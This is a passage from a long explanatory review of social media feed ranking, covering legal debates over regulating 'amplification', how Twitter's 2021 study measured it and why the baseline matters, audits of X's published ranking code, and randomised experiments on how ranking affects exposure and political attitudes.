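Another objection is that ranking gets blamed for what people do. Keller observes that dubious political emails circulated widely in the 1990s, and that false election stories go viral on WhatsApp, which doesn't rank messages. Stray and colleagues say the effects of recommendations are hard to separate from those of users' own posting and sharing. They add that much depends on other design decisions, such as how a service displays posts and which responses it allows. Cobbe and Singh themselves concede that extremism and disinformation often have other root causes, and that recommendations seem to have a fairly small effect on social fragmentation.

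Lazar replies that responsibility doesn't depend on having caused the problem. Governments have to protect people's freedom even when the threat comes from other citizens, and appeals to users to be nicer are unlikely to achieve much. That seems right, but it assumes that changing the ranking would change the outcome. Where false stories spread mainly through private messages, a rule about feeds would do little to stop them. Researchers can usefully ask how much an outcome changes when the ranking does, and they can measure this by giving different rankings to different users, regardless of who was originally at fault.

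### Free speech and free reach

In August 2018 Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, published "Free Speech Is Not the Same As Free Reach" in *Wired*. According to its subtitle, "bad faith politicking" about search algorithms was making it harder for technology companies to solve the real problems. The phrase thus began as a defence of companies against politicians, but others have since used it to argue for government action. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, quoted it in arguing that the debate over regulation should be about algorithmic decisions, not censoring particular posts.

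According to Lazar, the slogan's central idea is that a platform can deny a message a particular audience but can't stop a person from expressing it. Cobbe and Singh draw a legal conclusion from a similar idea, arguing that because nobody has a right to have a platform amplify their speech, regulation of recommending "can largely sidestep" the problem of free expression.

Keller, who was a lawyer at Google until 2015 and acknowledges the job's influence, accepts the slogan as a description of what companies may do. A platform can host a post without recommending it. But Keller objects that governments don't have the same freedom, and here Cobbe and Singh's inference fails. A newspaper has no duty to print anybody's letter, but a law forbidding newspapers to print letters on a certain subject would still be censorship.

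Keller first argues that American courts treat a burden on speech much like a ban. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cable companies limit access to pornographic channels, and held that the difference between burdening and banning speech is "but a matter of degree". A lower court later ruled that election officials could not restrict a web page's title more tightly than its text, because words on a page that nobody finds are of little use.

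The second step is that a company facing liability for unlawful posts will suppress doubtful ones, because a lawsuit may cost it far more than a mistaken demotion. There is a precedent in copyright law, which the government of Ecuador exploited by sending bogus notices to make American platforms take down critical reporting.

Laws against amplifying illegal material face a dilemma. If platforms can reliably recognise such material, the law should make them delete it rather than just demote it. If they can't, liability for ranking will lead them to suppress lawful posts, just as liability for hosting does. Because a feed ranks everything, a law that removed immunity for amplifying any unlawful post would expose the platform to claims over everything its users wrote.

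Keller wrote in 2021 that software was bad at understanding human communication, but language models are now much better at it. Even software that understood a post perfectly couldn't tell from the post alone whether an accusation in it was true. Better detection would also strengthen the case for deletion, as Keller foresaw.

The dilemma is less effective against Cobbe and Singh's main concern, which is lawful material that does damage only in bulk. Deleting it would be wrong, so a rule limiting its reach is the natural remedy. Keller answers that somebody would still have to define the material. The EU's "right to be forgotten", which dates from a 2014 court ruling, obliges search engines to drop certain results about a person even when the pages remain lawful. It shows that such a rule can exist, but also how much work it creates. Google had to decide, for example, how many years must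 pass before a convicted drunk driver can hide the conviction, and had assessed about four million pages by the time of Keller's essay.

How far the objection applies depends on the legal system. Keller allows that courts that weigh competing harms could treat a mistaken demotion as less serious than a mistaken deletion, since the post remains available. The incentive problem would remain, and may be worse with demotion, because people are less likely to notice that their posts have been demoted and complain.

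Some writers look for rules that ignore content. *Free Speech, Not Free Amplification* (2025) compares ranking rules to the limits that courts have long allowed on loudspeakers. Tam's *Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves* (2025) proposes limits on the volume of online speech. Keller considers a "circuit breaker" that would stop a service from amplifying any item past a numerical limit, and thinks courts might uphold it. But such a limit would most affect breaking news, including videos like that of George Floyd's death. Limits on growth can also entrench accounts that are already popular. If accounts could add no more than 10% to their following each day, one with 100 followers could gain ten in a day, while one with a million could gain 100,000.

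The legal scholar Nita Farahany reads the Supreme Court as having since suggested that algorithmic curation is itself protected speech. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025), from the American free-market think tank R Street, also argues that many laws on feeds raise serious constitutional problems.

Keller prefers remedies from privacy and competition law. Users could stop a service from ranking by what they clicked late at night, or could choose a ranking supplied by their church or a favourite news outlet while staying on the same network. These remedies make sense only for ranking systems, so they support the argument from levers, even though Keller rejects amplification as a basis for liability over content. Keller admits that more choice does nothing for people who worry about what everybody else will choose.

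### Questions for the cases

Any law on ranking has to specify what triggers a duty. The trigger might be the use of profiling, the number or age of a service's users, or evidence of harm. Cobbe and Singh base theirs mainly on the source of the items, with heavier consequences after repeated failures. A trigger based on profiling would not cover a list of trending topics that is the same for everyone, however many people it misled.

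The law must also say who bears the duty. This is usually the company that runs the service, but the answer is less obvious if Keller's proposal succeeds and a user's church ranks their feed on a network the church doesn't run. The church would choose the ranking weights, while the network would hold the posts and data.

The law can regulate different parts of the system. It could tell a service what content not to promote, but that approach faces Keller's objection. It could also forbid a certain objective, such as maximising time spent, restrict the data that the system may use, or regulate design, for example by requiring an option to turn recommendations off. The Congressional Research Service sorts US state laws on platforms into those that restrict minors' access, target content, target design or require disclosure. A single law can fit more than one of these categories, and in the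 United States a court's choice between them may determine whether the law is upheld.

The remaining question is who may inspect the system. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues in *Layered oversight and scrutiny* that only the platforms know how their systems work and affect people. Its *Towards Responsible Recommending* asks for public explanations, aggregate figures on demoted content, and access for independent researchers. Cobbe and Singh propose that services log what they recommend and provide summaries to the public and full detail to regulators. They warn that disclosure alone can leave users with information they can't act on. Full logs would also show what each person had been reading and watching, so a law that opened them to outsiders would have to protect users' privacy.

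## Twitter's timeline and the problem of measuring amplification

Measuring amplification requires a baseline, and outsiders rarely have a good one. When Twitter began to personalise its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it created a baseline by keeping a randomly chosen 1% of its users on a chronological feed and leaving them there.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared that group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the remaining accounts. Several of the researchers worked at Twitter. The study was the first large measurement of its kind, and much of the later work uses its definition or disputes it.

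### The formula and the results

The measure starts with reach, the number of people in an audience who came across at least one tweet from a given set, such as all the tweets by one party's politicians in a day. A tweet counted if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification compares the share of people reached in each group:

amplification = (share of the ranked group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1

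If a party's tweets reach 15% of the people with ranked feeds and 10% of those with chronological feeds, its amplification is +50%. Equal shares give 0%, and +200% means the share in the ranked group is three times the share in the chronological group.

The study covered tweets posted from April to mid-August 2020 by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, and counted only readers in the legislator's own country. Every major party reached more people through ranked feeds than through chronological ones. All parties can gain at once because their tweets can displace other posts, and because ranked feeds also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

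The team then compared the largest mainstream party on the left with the largest on the right. In the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain and Canada, the party on the right received more amplification. The gap was especially wide in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding top government officials did not change the pattern.

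Far-left and far-right parties, such as Vox in Spain and the AfD in Germany, generally received less amplification than moderate parties in the same country. These results do not support the popular belief that feeds favour the political fringes.

Amplification of individual politicians ranged from below zero to +400%, with no statistically significant link to party. There can still be a gap between left and right when politicians are measured as groups, because those in the same party share readers.

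If two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's readership from 10 people to 20, each politician's amplification is +100%, but the parties' amplification can differ. In party A, the two politicians share no readers in the chronological feed and share all 20 in the ranked feed. The party reaches 20 people in both feeds, so its amplification is 0%. In party B, they share all 10 readers in the chronological feed and none in the ranked feed. The party goes from 10 readers to 40, which is +300%. A party's figure therefore depends partly on how widely the ranking system spreads its members across the public.

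For the United States, the team also tracked about 100 million tweets that linked to news articles, and sorted the outlets using two independent ratings of media bias, from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The effects were much smaller than for politicians. Outlets that AllSides puts on the left, for instance, were amplified by 12%. On the AllSides ratings, partisan outlets were amplified more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. On the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left was amplified noticeably less than most other groups. The two companies disagree mainly about outlets on the left, so the finding depends partly on which ratings are used.

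### What the study left unexplained

The study did not identify a cause. Randomised trials normally assume that treating one person does not affect another, but this is false on Twitter. People with chronological feeds still see what their friends retweet, and most of those friends have ranked feeds. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the difference between the groups, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the system under test kept changing.

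The reason the right did better is also unknown. Huszár and colleagues pointed to research suggesting that parties use Twitter in different ways. CSMaP's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?*, an article from a research centre at New York University, raises the possibility that opponents reply to politicians' tweets to mock them, and that the ranking system treats the replies as a sign of interest and shows the tweets to more people. This would fit the code Twitter published in 2023, which gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, but the company did not publish the weights it used in 2020.

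### One feed, three baselines

The chronological feed was a sensible baseline for Twitter, which already had one. But other baselines are available, and the choice can turn amplification into its opposite. Suppose that posts on some topic make up 5% of the ranked feed:

| Baseline | Topic's share of the baseline | Topic's share of the ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 2% | 5% | +150% |
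| Chronological feed | 4% | 5% | +25% |
| What users say they want | 6% | 5% | about −17% |

About the same feed, a campaigner who thinks the topic is harmful can accurately say that the service more than doubled the topic's prominence, and the service can accurately reply that users got less of it than they asked for.

Each baseline also reflects choices. Inventory includes spam and posts in languages the user can't read. The chronological feed depends on whom people follow and how often those accounts post. Survey answers depend on the wording of the question, and people may ask for more serious material than they would read.

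Chronological order favours frequent posters. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* that it also has no defence against spam. An account can therefore lower its measured amplification relative to a chronological baseline by posting more.

Suppose an account posts once a day and reaches 20% of people with chronological feeds and 40% of people with ranked ones. Its amplification is +100%. It then starts posting 20 times a day. Its chronological reach rises to 80%, because almost anyone who opens the app finds one of its posts near the top. Its ranked reach rises only to 60%, because the system marks down repeated posts by the same author. Amplification falls to −25%, so judged by the formula alone, ranking appears to disadvantage this spammer, even though the account now reaches 50% more people in ranked feeds than before.

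### How much of the system to count

Dean Eckles, a social scientist at MIT who testified to the US Senate about ranking in 2021, has also pointed out that such studies compare two rankings of the same content. Twitter's chronological group read tweets written for a service on which nearly everybody had a ranked feed. A politician who had learned that provocative tweets did well would have written them for all readers, including the 1% in the chronological group. If Twitter had moved everyone to a chronological feed, people would have posted differently, and the experiment did not measure how those posts would have spread.

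Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich (2023), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call the Twitter study the best example to date of measuring amplification on a real platform, but they object to treating the main ranking model as "the algorithm". They use the term for the entire system, because search, moderation models, suggestions of accounts to follow and hand-written business rules all affect what people see, along with the ranking model. What people see affects whom they follow, which in turn feeds back into the ranking.

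If a service has spent years suggesting certain accounts to new users, those accounts will have more followers and will appear more often in chronological feeds. Using the chronological feed as the baseline therefore treats the results of past favouritism as neutral.

Lum and Lazovich illustrate the problem with a simulation of 100 accounts that have statistically identical interests. In each round, every account posts, the system shows each user the most relevant posts, and the user has a 5% chance of following each account shown. The system also gives a few accounts a boost unrelated to relevance. After 50 rounds, the researchers varied the boost and compared the favoured accounts' exposure in the ranked and chronological feeds. With a small boost, the favoured accounts got less exposure from the ranked feed than from the chronological one, so ranking seemed to disadvantage them. Even with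 a very large boost, measured amplification was barely above zero. This is a toy model, and real accounts also gain followers on merit, but it shows how followers gained through past boosts can hide a current one.

### The word in draft laws

A researcher can deal with these problems by reporting several baselines, but a court has to reach one verdict. Bills before the US Congress and drafts of the EU's Digital Services Act used the word "amplification". Stray and colleagues found that none defined it precisely, and identified three meanings in use.

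"Amplification" sometimes meant greater reach than an item would have had under a different design. A judge would have to choose that design, decide whether to count views, clicks or shares, and decide how large an increase qualified as amplification. For YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be useless as a comparison.

Other definitions covered any display of an item. The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, a US bill, referred to enhancing the prominence of information "with respect to other information". Because a page has limited room, showing any item makes it more prominent than the items left out.

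The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, another US bill, came closer to treating amplification as a loss of user control. It exempted orderings that a reasonable user would find obvious, including chronological, alphabetical and random order and order by number of views. It also exempted results the user had "specifically" searched for. Stray and colleagues ask whether someone who searched for "politics" and got conspiracy theories about politicians had asked for them.

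The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act also covered amplification that relied on information specific to an individual. Read literally, this includes a chronological feed, because the list of accounts a person follows is information about that person. So the feed that Huszár and colleagues used as their baseline could have counted as amplification. Stray and colleagues would rather lawmakers named their actual concern, such as an item reaching a certain percentage more people under one system than under another, or the user having no control over seeing it.

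### Audits from outside

Researchers without access to a platform's own experiments mostly use one of two methods. In a sock-puppet audit, they run automated accounts that pose as users and record what the service shows them. In a data donation study, real users let researchers collect what appears in their feeds, often through a browser extension. Sock puppets let researchers control what each account follows, but they don't behave like real people. Donated feeds reflect real behaviour, although the people who agree to share them may not be typical users.

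Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared ranked and chronological feeds donated by about 800 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected roughly the first ten tweets from each of a participant's two feeds, and the participant then answered questions about each tweet. Among political tweets, 62% of those in ranked feeds expressed anger, against 52% in chronological feeds, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38%. Dividing the ranked share by the chronological share gives an amplification of about 19% for anger and 21% for hostility. Each participant supplied both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the gap.

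The participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed, but they did not prefer the political tweets that ranking had chosen. When the researchers reordered the tweets by these stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but people might see more posts that agreed with their own views.

A later study measured amplification against people's values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds on the same scale. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The article attributes this to people engaging more with material they disagree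 with. Values are a rough guide to what someone wants from a feed, and the researchers accept that ranking by values could produce feeds that merely echo their users.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 sock puppets on X for six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Some followed left-leaning accounts, some followed right-leaning ones, and others had neither leaning. The audit focused on posts from accounts the sock puppets did not follow, which make up about half of a typical "For You" feed. A few popular accounts received a large share of the exposure in every group, and the largest share among right-leaning sock puppets. Left-leaning and right-leaning sock puppets both saw more posts from their own side and fewer from the other. The default feed for new accounts leaned right.

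The Twitter formula can't be applied to that last result, because a new user who follows nobody has an empty chronological feed, which leaves nothing to divide by. The feed leaned right compared with an even political balance, which is another baseline. The lean may have come from the ranking, or from an inventory in which right-leaning accounts were busier or more popular that autumn. The finding that a few accounts dominated depends less on the choice of baseline, because a researcher can measure how unevenly authors share a feed without choosing a second feed for comparison. Lum and Lazovich also favour measures that need no neutral baseline.

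These audits measured what people saw, not whether it had lasting effects on their political attitudes. Nature Asia (2026) describes an experiment on 4,965 X users that did find some movement towards conservative priorities.

### What X's published code shows and hides

Audits of feeds can show that a system favours something, but they usually can't show why. Reading the source code might help, but Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study, of mobile news apps, had done so.

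Twitter's code release of March 2023 was supposed to let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", but it didn't. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* found that the data, key parameters, feature sets and model weights were absent or abstracted. A companion file did list the engagement weights, but it had already been changed by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which warned that the list would stay useful only if Twitter kept it up to date.

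To audit the 2025 release, which ran to about 615,000 lines, Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until the trail either ended in something they could read or left the published files. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider could learn:

- For some, both the logic and the numbers were public, such as the formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100.
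- For others the logic was public but the live numbers might differ. The code cut the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts to 75%, for example, but X could override that default.
- Some were only a visible request to a hidden service, as when the system asked the language model Grok to annotate a post.
- A few were just a name, such as an internal table of "evergreen" content.

The components that filtered and ranked posts mostly fell into the last two groups. Bekavac and Mayer found that adding Grok had made this worse. The release also contained 2023 code that the live system no longer used, including 36 references to parameters that a careless reader would mistake for gaps.

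In January 2026 X published the newer system built around a transformer, at first without the weights. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, argued in its *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that any political slant is now in the trained model instead of in readable instructions. In his view, a model trained to predict likes, replies and reposts would favour populist and right-wing accounts because insults and outrage attract reactions. This is plausible, and the 2025 audits are consistent with parts of it, but testing it requires the trained model and the posts it scored, not just the code.

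The August 2026 release went much further. It included the weights, and *Auf GitHub*, a German news report by Pensler, adds that it covered the filters for problematic posts and that people could run parts of the ranking system outside X. X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach. It also began testing a tool that, according to Social Media Today, lets users with at least ten posts in the past month download the labels X put on their accounts and posts during that month. The labels can show an author that X may have restricted a post, but they don't include an estimate of how many people would otherwise have seen it, which is needed to measure amplification.

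X has kept updating the code. In the release of early December 2026, Mick, who reads each version with the help of a language model, counted 211 changed files and about 15,000 new lines. One addition, still switched off, would cut a post's score by 70% if it comes from an unfollowed account and attracts unusually many reposts or link clicks relative to its likes. Another new rule limits the early push for smaller accounts' posts to people who read the post's language. The public files still lacked the final switch for the penalty on posts that fish for replies.

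The Digital Services Act did not require X to release any of this, although the European Commission has opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok in the EU. Even complete code would not let an outsider calculate amplification. A researcher would also need the posts available on a given day and the histories of the users who opened the app, and would have to run both the ranking system and a baseline on that data. The code and the data must also come from the same period. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system instead of the current one because the 2023 system had distributed the posts in their collection. X can't publish its users' histories without exposing what they read, so a new measurement like the one from 2021 would require X to run it or give researchers protected access.

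## Experiments that changed the ranking

An audit can show that a ranked feed contains more angry posts than a chronological one, but not whether reading it makes people angrier. To find that out, researchers have to assign users to different rankings at random and compare them afterwards. Without random assignment, the comparison would mix the effects of the ranking with those of users' own tastes, because people choose whom to follow and what to click.

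These experiments measure exposure (what appears on a person's screen) and attitudes (what the person thinks and feels). One measure of exposure is the share of posts from unreliable sources, while attitudes are usually measured by survey. A new ranking can greatly change exposure without changing attitudes.

The attitude researchers have studied most is affective polarisation, the hostility that supporters of one party feel towards those of another. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They report changes in degrees or in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

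### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta's researchers and a team of outside academics together ran some of the largest experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The feeds they tested no longer exist, but most later studies are still responses to the results.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds from late September to late December. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from untrustworthy sources rose because Facebook's ranking system demoted sources that repeatedly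 shared misinformation and a chronological feed does not, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* points out.

Although exposure changed a great deal, the team found no significant difference in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or voting.

Two related experiments on Facebook changed what people saw in their feeds but did not measurably change their opinions. One removed all reshared posts. Content from untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, and people knew less about the news. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes the other, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in its sample and found no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

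The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) objected to the common reading of these results as showing that ranking has no effect on polarisation. He argued that they showed only that the effect was less than about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly the smallest the experiments could detect. By his figures, affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year. The surveys came, on average, about six weeks after the feeds changed, so a feed change would have had to undo about a year of national polarisation in that time to be detected.

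### The emergency changes

A dispute over the chronological experiment began when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Because the ranked feed was the comparison group, the changes altered the comparison while the experiment was running.

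Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the fraction of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, the gap would have been about 22% without them. This calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods don't match exactly. But it suggests that Facebook's ranking reduced untrustworthy content even in ordinary times, by perhaps half as much as the original figure implied.

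The changes may also have affected the result on attitudes. If Meta made the ranked feed calmer, the two groups' feeds differed less than they would have in a normal month, which would leave a smaller difference in attitudes to measure.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The caveat was fair, but readers could not have inferred from it that the system had changed partway through. The argument has since widened to companies' control over research. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of an exchange with two members of the 2020 team, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues add that academics preregister their experiments, publishing their plans in advance, while platforms don't have to announce even major changes to their ranking.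 A company that knew it was being studied could make its feed look better during the study.

In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger complains more broadly that nobody can repeat the experiments. Instagram moved to a much more heavily ranked feed in 2021, two years before the results appeared.

### Changing what the ranking favours

Switching to a chronological feed changes several things at once. Facebook users who were switched saw less incivility but more political and untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled each other out. A more precise test would change one kind of post and leave the rest of the feed alone, which until recently only the platforms could do.

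*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rerank X feeds without the platform's cooperation. *Science* published the study in 2025 under the title *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. When a participant opened X's "For You" feed on a computer, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked the political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The system flagged posts that showed at least four of the eight, and the server returned the feed in a new order about three seconds later.

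In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans took part. After a three-day baseline, the changes ran for seven days. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The researchers had no access to X's inventory, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds.

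People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of the national trend. Both shifts are only narrowly statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, removing nine in ten hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. The position of the added posts may have mattered, but the estimates are probably too imprecise to compare.

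In short surveys inside the feed, anger also fell by about five points on a 100-point scale when hostile posts moved down, and rose by about five when more appeared. The survey after the experiment found no such difference, so the effect on mood was probably brief. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes to the feed had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

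A week is a short time, and X is one service. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for six months on X, Facebook and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking methods, picked three of the entries and added two of their own. The 9,386 participants kept the platforms' usual ranking or got one of these five:

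- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, in which liberals took a typically conservative position or the reverse.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to find valuable.
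- The last added news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The fourth resembles the bridging rule that Ovadya and Thorburn proposed, but it uses a language model's guess instead of evidence that people on both sides had liked a post.

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, as they became a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own. The researchers compare this change to two and a half years of the national trend. Individually, only the second ranking (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044) had a significant effect.

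The 2020 Facebook experiments could only detect effects of about 0.03 or more, so they would probably have reported this effect of 0.027 as no effect. The two sets of results can therefore both be right, and both suggest that changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months has at most a small effect on political hostility.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got added news or challenges to stereotypes. These rankings added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and may have pushed out posts they valued. There was no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party, or even knowledge of the news.

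Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The increase on X under an outsider's ranking suggests that the platform's own ranking was not holding people's attention as well as it could. A more civil feed may therefore reduce time spent less than is often assumed, though these were desktop users, and most people use social media on their phones.

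### Switching on and switching off

The 2020 experiments turned off ranking for people who were used to ranked feeds. The results show what ranking does only if turning it off reverses the effect of turning it on.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the study that found some movement towards conservative priorities, tested the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using "For You" and the rest "Following", so some users in each group switched feeds while the others kept theirs for comparison.

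The table gives effects in standard deviations. For attitudes, a positive number means a shift in the conservative direction or, on Ukraine, in the pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
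| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect of switching on is statistically significant except the last, and no effect of switching off is. If switching off had the opposite effect of switching on, it should have moved the combined attitudes by about −0.12. The estimate is +0.02, which is precise enough to rule out an effect of that size.

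Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed people more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. It also favoured conservative posts, much as Huszár and colleagues had found under the company's previous owners. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn ranking off keep the accounts that it led them to follow. Lum and Lazovich's simulation had suggested that the effects of past boosts could be hidden in a list of followed accounts, and something similar seemed to be happening to these real users.

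The explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Nobody in the study switched ranking on and then off, so the persistence is inferred from two separate groups. The effects of switching on come from about 1,200 people who had earlier opted out of X's default feed, and they may differ from other users in ways that no survey captured. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other traits. Views shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

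If the explanation is right, the lack of an effect in 2020 is to be expected, because the participants had spent years on ranked feeds. An option to turn off ranking may then do less for existing users than for new ones.

Gauthier and colleagues find further support in a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised. Cunningham disputes this reading because the fall came largely from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand their own side or the other. The study's two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly.

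### What users would have watched anyway

Researchers have debated whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards extreme videos or people seek them out. Studies with automated accounts tended to find that following recommendations led to more partisan material. Studies of real viewing histories found that people mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as through subscriptions and links on other sites.

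*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. It used the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from those suggestions, and one picked at random from the homepage.

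The accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the accounts that copied real people. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the player adjusted completely after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90.

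Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' own preferences explain most of what they watch. The experiment shows that YouTube was not pushing these people further than they were already going. But it measures preference as the gap between what the real person watched and what the recommendations offered, and the real person's choices may have been partly shaped by years of earlier recommendations. The result also applies only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its system and said the change had cut viewing of "borderline" videos by 50% to 70%. Bots have no opinions to change, so the study measures exposure but not attitudes.

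*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation, based on a simulation, for why earlier studies using bots had found a drift towards extremes. The simulation had 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Each user got a different amount of value from each topic, and the far-left and far-right videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The system recommended videos that similar users had watched.

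When the simulated users clicked at random, as many bots do, their recommendations shifted toward the extremes wherever they had started. For users who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users instead chose according to how much they valued each video, those who started in the centre rarely saw extreme videos, because the system learned that they didn't pick them.

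The simulation also measures amplification against a different baseline, what people would have chosen from the entire catalogue without recommendations. If far-right videos account for 5% of the total value a user gets from the catalogue, the system amplifies them when they make up more than 5% of what that user watches. By this standard, the system reduced consumption of extreme videos even though random clicking led towards them.

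The model's result depends on the videos having a small, devoted audience, whether or not they are political, so videos about Japanese carpentry would behave the same way. The researchers compare the model to an existence proof because it shows, with settings they chose for the purpose, one way the conflicting findings could both be true. The model also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. That looks doubtful, at least for X, because Gauthier and colleagues found that exposure changed whom people followed.

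### What trials on individuals miss

Like the Twitter study, all the experiments on real people left most other users on the usual ranking. Milli and colleagues note that this design leaves out "general equilibrium" effects, which arise when a change reaches enough people to alter what everyone produces.

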